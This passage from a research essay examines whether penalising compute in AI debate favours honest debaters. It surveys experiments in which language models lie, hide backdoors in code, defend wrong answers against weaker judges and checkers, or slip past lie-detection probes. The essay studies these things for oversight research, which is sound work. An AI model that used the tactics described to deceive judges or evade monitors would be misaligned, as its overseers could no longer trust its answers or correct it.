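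Bob might agree because theorists usually define his objective as losing as few debates as possible in the worst case. In that case, Alice has the right answer and the good argument every time, and Bob loses every debate. By that standard, always agreeing is as good as any other strategy. If Bob always agrees, the pair gets at least a quarter of all rounds wrong on average.

Lechner and colleagues propose scoring Bob by his *regret*, the number of debates he lost minus the number Alice had made impossible to win. A Bob who minimises this always objects, and the pair makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long training lasts. Adding a compute penalty to the usual objective would probably make things worse, since agreeing is likely to take less computation than any other reply.

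Minimising regret does not solve every problem. In another example, the correct answer to almost every question is "no", but the argument that will convince the judge is different each time and can't be predicted from earlier rounds. An Alice with the right answer still loses half of her debates to a Bob who objects. Opposed debaters that minimise their worst-case regret can get as many as half of the answers wrong. Debaters that cooperate, both choosing their arguments to find out the truth with as few mistakes as possible, get at most one wrong. It is unclear how a developer would train models to cooperate in this way, because the developer doesn't have the true answers that would reveal the mistakes.

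Lechner and colleagues work out exactly how many mistakes the best pair of cooperating debaters that don't randomise can be forced to make. They call this number the debate learning dimension. It depends on which rules the judge might be using and on the length of the debates. If it is infinite, no such pair can learn the truth with a limited number of mistakes.

All of this assumes that the judge is never wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, *k* wrong labels lead to about *k* mistakes, plus some terms that matter less as *k* grows. In debate, *k* wrong verdicts can lead to mistakes in proportion to *k* times the debate learning dimension. If the dimension is 10 and the judge is wrong in 100 out of 10,000 debates, the debaters could give on the order of 1,000 wrong answers. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some sets of possible judges,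 no learner can avoid this scaling.

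## What experiments with language models show

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have added a compute penalty to a debate and measured whether it helps honest debaters. Existing experiments each test a single premise of the argument for such a penalty, mostly indirectly. Some measure how often a liar wins, some train debaters, and a few count how many tokens a model uses when it lies.

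### Debates between unequal sides

Premise 5 requires that an honest debater can still refute a liar. A demanding test would use a liar that is a larger model than its honest opponent or can reason for longer, but hardly anyone has tried this. Most experimenters give both debaters the same weights, as Irving and colleagues proposed, and instead vary the gap between the debaters and the judge.

In an experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B argued about fictional worlds. The debaters could read a page-long description of each world, but the judge could not. The judge was either the same model or one with only 8 billion parameters, and it could ask a checker, another copy of the larger model, whether the description supported particular claims. There were 106 questions and three debates on each. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

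| Claims the judge could check | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The liar usually lost, but allowing the judges a few checks made them less accurate. In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the liar and then trusted the liar. In about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, the checker wrongly rejected a claim from the honest side. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that someone had paid a penalty "without dispute". The checker answered "no" because the text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it. The larger judge made no mistakes when allowed 20 checks, but that result covers only 39 debates.

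An honest debater can lose because of a faulty check, however well it argues. The experiment doesn't show how much compute lying takes, since both sides made the same number of statements and nobody counted tokens. Each question also came with a wrong answer and a suggested argument for it, which probably saved the dishonest debater some work.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the gap more systematically in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Thirteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to the early-2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, acted as debaters and as judges on 20 questions from each of four datasets. More capable models were better judges on three of the datasets. More capable debaters did about as well as weaker ones, which is unsurprising when both sides improve together.

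From these results, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the debaters' Elo rating were 400 points above the judge's. (Elo ratings are used to rank chess players, and a player with a 400-point lead should win ten games out of eleven.) Their estimates for three other games between a deceiver and an overseer range from 9.4% to 13.5%. Debate's higher figure is close to the 50% that a judge would get by guessing between two answers. It is also an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart.

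In the game Mafia, one player secretly eliminates the others at night, and during the day everyone talks and votes on whom to remove. One model played the killer and another played the five villagers, so a liar could face honest opponents of different ability. More capable models did better in both roles, but the villagers gained more from extra ability than the killer did. In another game, one model hid a backdoor in a program and a second model looked for it. Extra ability helped the deceiver more than the overseer, because more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, although their working backdoors were no harder to detect. Neither result shows how much computation each side used.

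Some experiments match different models against each other, but their scoring can hide how much a stronger model gains when it lies. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes matches where the two models swap sides and the researchers average the scores, because some answers are easier to defend than others. The average measures which model is more persuasive overall. Measuring that gain would require the stronger model's win rate on the wrong answers alone.

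### Human judges and weak judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested recent models with human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar technologies, each with three turns of at most 100 words. Each debater had to keep the same general position in every debate on a topic, so that it couldn't exploit ambiguous wording. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

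The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. When a single model instead argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

This is an improvement, but the liar still won about 42% of the debates, even though it had to keep to one position. The honest side led by only 0.15 wins per debate, so lying would score better on average if the honest debater's compute penalty exceeded the liar's by more than 0.15 wins. Groups of judges did better, and weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. At that accuracy, the lead would double to about 0.31, so developers might protect honesty better by adding judges than by penalising debaters.

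Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that drop could be due to chance. These results matter for a compute penalty because models would probably judge most of the debates in training.

Earlier experiments also had mixed results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debate helped when debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that it helped inconsistently when debaters lacked this advantage. According to Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues have since found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

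All these win rates may underestimate how well dishonest debaters can do. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which reports an experiment with human debaters, acknowledges that its judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters made mistakes or gave up too easily. Models could fail in the same ways when researchers ask them to lie but don't train them to win by lying.

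### Prover-estimator debate in practice

Premise 6 is that training finds the honest strategy when that strategy is the better one. Guan and Hou (2026) tested this in *When Debate Fails* for prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They describe their trial as the first to train language models in the complete protocol.

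The questions were multiple-choice and concerned long passages. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama 3.2 1B, and Guan and Hou later tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge, checking the last subclaim of each debate several times and using the majority verdict. Training lasted up to 100 iterations for the smallest model. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every iteration, penalising the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's verdicts, and updated the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth iteration.

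Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors varied widely from one iteration to the next. The smallest prover hardly changed from the model it started as, and its average reward was mostly negative. Larger models did not solve the problem, although the largest took four days to train. In a sample debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could read the passage.

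Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, meaning that incentives that work in theory don't become something gradient descent can learn. Their evidence seems too weak to support this conclusion. The prover learned only after every fifth iteration, so it had about 20 updates in 100 iterations and little chance to change. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the limitations. They also claim that the agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator, but a prover that barely changed can't have learned to do that.

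The trial also did not measure obfuscation, the problem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol to solve. The theorem assumes stable arguments and an estimator that responds well to the prover. Neither condition held here, so the trial does not contradict the theorem. It shows that the right incentives have little effect if the models can't yet split a claim sensibly. The same noise would probably have hidden the effect of a small compute penalty.

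Training on simpler debates has gone better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training with feedback from an AI judge, whose mistakes a model can exploit to raise its score. The researchers compared an answer from Alice alone, an answer followed by Bob's criticism, and an answer followed by Bob's criticism and Alice's reply. To weaken the judge, they turned off its reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Training with Alice's reply under the weak judge was nearly as accurate as training without her reply under the normal judge.

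One extra turn can therefore make up for much of a judge's weakness, at least on the problems in this experiment. A compute penalty that led Alice to skip her reply would remove that benefit. Better accuracy doesn't prove that the debaters are honest. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

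### What a single lie costs

The idea that lying takes mental effort is familiar from psychology. A liar has to recall the truth, hold it back and say something else, while watching whether the listener believes the lie. People tend to take longer to respond when they lie, although psychologists dispute how large the difference is and how useful it is for detecting lies.

*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models for a similar effect. Each model answered 210 multiple-choice questions many times, with instructions to play a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter" who doesn't care whether an answer is true. At least 99.9% of the truth-tellers' answers were right, and 96% to 98% of the liars' answers were wrong. The table compares how many reasoning tokens the models wrote in each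 role.

| Model | Liar ÷ truth-teller | Bullshitter ÷ truth-teller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The figures for Gemma leave out answers it gave without reasoning. Gemma skipped reasoning for 28.4% of its answers as a truth-teller but only 5.8% as a liar, so the overall gap is wider than the table shows.

The honest side used fewer tokens than the deceptive side with all three models, and only about 30% as many with Qwen. A penalty on tokens would have favoured the honest side even without any questioning. This is the most direct evidence for premise 2, that the deceptive side does not need much less compute at the start.

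But the questions were easy enough for the models to get almost all of them right. On harder questions, a liar may be able to skip the work of finding the right answer. If a question has four options, for example, a random choice is wrong 75% of the time.

The reasoning of the models that lied also shows that they often identified the right answer first, then ruled it out and chose among the other options, sometimes by ranking them. This resembles a model that works out the truth and hides it, whereas a human simulator could skip identifying the right answer.

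The bullshitter wrote more tokens than the truth-teller in every model, and more than the liar in Qwen. Morales and colleagues had expected it to write the fewest, since it doesn't have to keep track of the truth. One likely reason for the result is that both untruthful roles are confusing. Qwen spent part of its reasoning on what a bullshitter would do and whether the instructions were a test of its safety rules. A model that had learned during training to lie would not have to interpret such instructions, so its lies might take much less reasoning.

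Role-play causes another problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes, which are tools for detecting lies from a model's internal states. Many of the probes failed on a set of 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. It is unclear what counts as the truth for a model in such a role, so a lie that is part of a role may not take the same amount of compute as one a model tells for its own ends.

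A short lie may need no extra tokens. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes a Llama model told to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. The model processes a fixed sequence of formatting tokens before every answer. While it processed these tokens, false answers such as Sydney and Perth already appeared in its internal predictions, and it then answered "Melbourne". A truthful answer follows the same formatting tokens, so a penalty on tokens would treat the two alike. Morales and colleagues also cite a 2024 hackathon report in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, which doesn't reason before it answers, wrote fewer tokens when it deceived.

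### What shorter reasoning does to honesty

A compute penalty encourages a model to reason less, so its effect depends on how shorter reasoning changes honesty, as well as on how much compute each lie takes. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) tested models on dilemmas where being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise. When the models had to choose immediately, they preferred the honest option about 80% of the time. They became more honest when they reasoned first, and honesty generally increased with the length of the reasoning, which was set at 1 to 64 sentences.

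The content of the reasoning explains only part of this. When another model tried to predict the decision from the reasoning, it was right about 97% of the time for honest decisions but only 53% for deceptive ones, which is close to guessing. Rewording the dilemma or generating a new response also reversed deceptive decisions much more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to leave a deceptive answer and settle on an honest one.

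This is compatible with the finding that liars reason for longer. Morales and colleagues told the models whether to lie and measured the length of the reasoning, while Yuan and colleagues set the length and measured how often the models chose deception. A compute penalty is more like the second experiment because it changes the length, so it could make deception more common even if each lie takes more tokens than the truth. But recommending deception in a dilemma is very different from defending a false claim in a debate, and nobody has shown that the effect also occurs in debates.

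### Lies under questioning

None of these experiments measures how much more compute a lie takes once someone questions it, which is the subject of premise 3. Morales and colleagues reset the model's memory after each question, so a lying model never had to keep its answers consistent. They cite earlier work by Pacchiardi and colleagues, who asked models unrelated yes-or-no questions after a lie. The pattern of answers helped to identify the models that had lied, which suggests that follow-up questions can expose a lie, but not that they increase the compute it takes.

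In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to 198 difficult science questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, could challenge it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). In a second version, they also told Sonnet that its questioner was smaller and that it should keep its defence convincing. Haiku then accepted 18 (9.1%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

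Honest mistakes were harder to catch than deliberate lies. When Sonnet tried to answer the same questions correctly, Haiku accepted 7 of its 47 wrong first answers without change (14.9%) and 101 of its 151 right ones (66.9%). The numbers are small, and Sonnet's mistakes were probably on the questions hardest to check. But this test may be more relevant to the SmartVault than the one with deliberate lies, because a human simulator's errors are the mistakes a person would make rather than lies it has to invent.

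Zhang and colleagues report that Haiku's challenges no longer helped on 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems.

| Model that answers and model that questions | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 73.5% |

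Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones, while Gemini clearly favoured right answers. Questioning seems to work only if the questioner understands enough to choose a useful challenge and recognise a bad reply. No opponent argued for the right answer, and the questioner could accept an answer without challenging anything, so these experiments were not debates. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much computation the lies took.

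Good questions also take work to produce. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) tests ways to write follow-up questions that expose inconsistencies in a model's explanations. The best methods combined language models with other techniques, and more than 55% of their usable questions got the highest score from at least two human raters. For the best method that used only a language model, less than half of the questions scored highly. Asking more questions lowered their average quality. Long explanations with several ideas may give a questioner more chances to find a contradiction, so a compute penalty that shortens a liar's answers could make its lies easier to defend.
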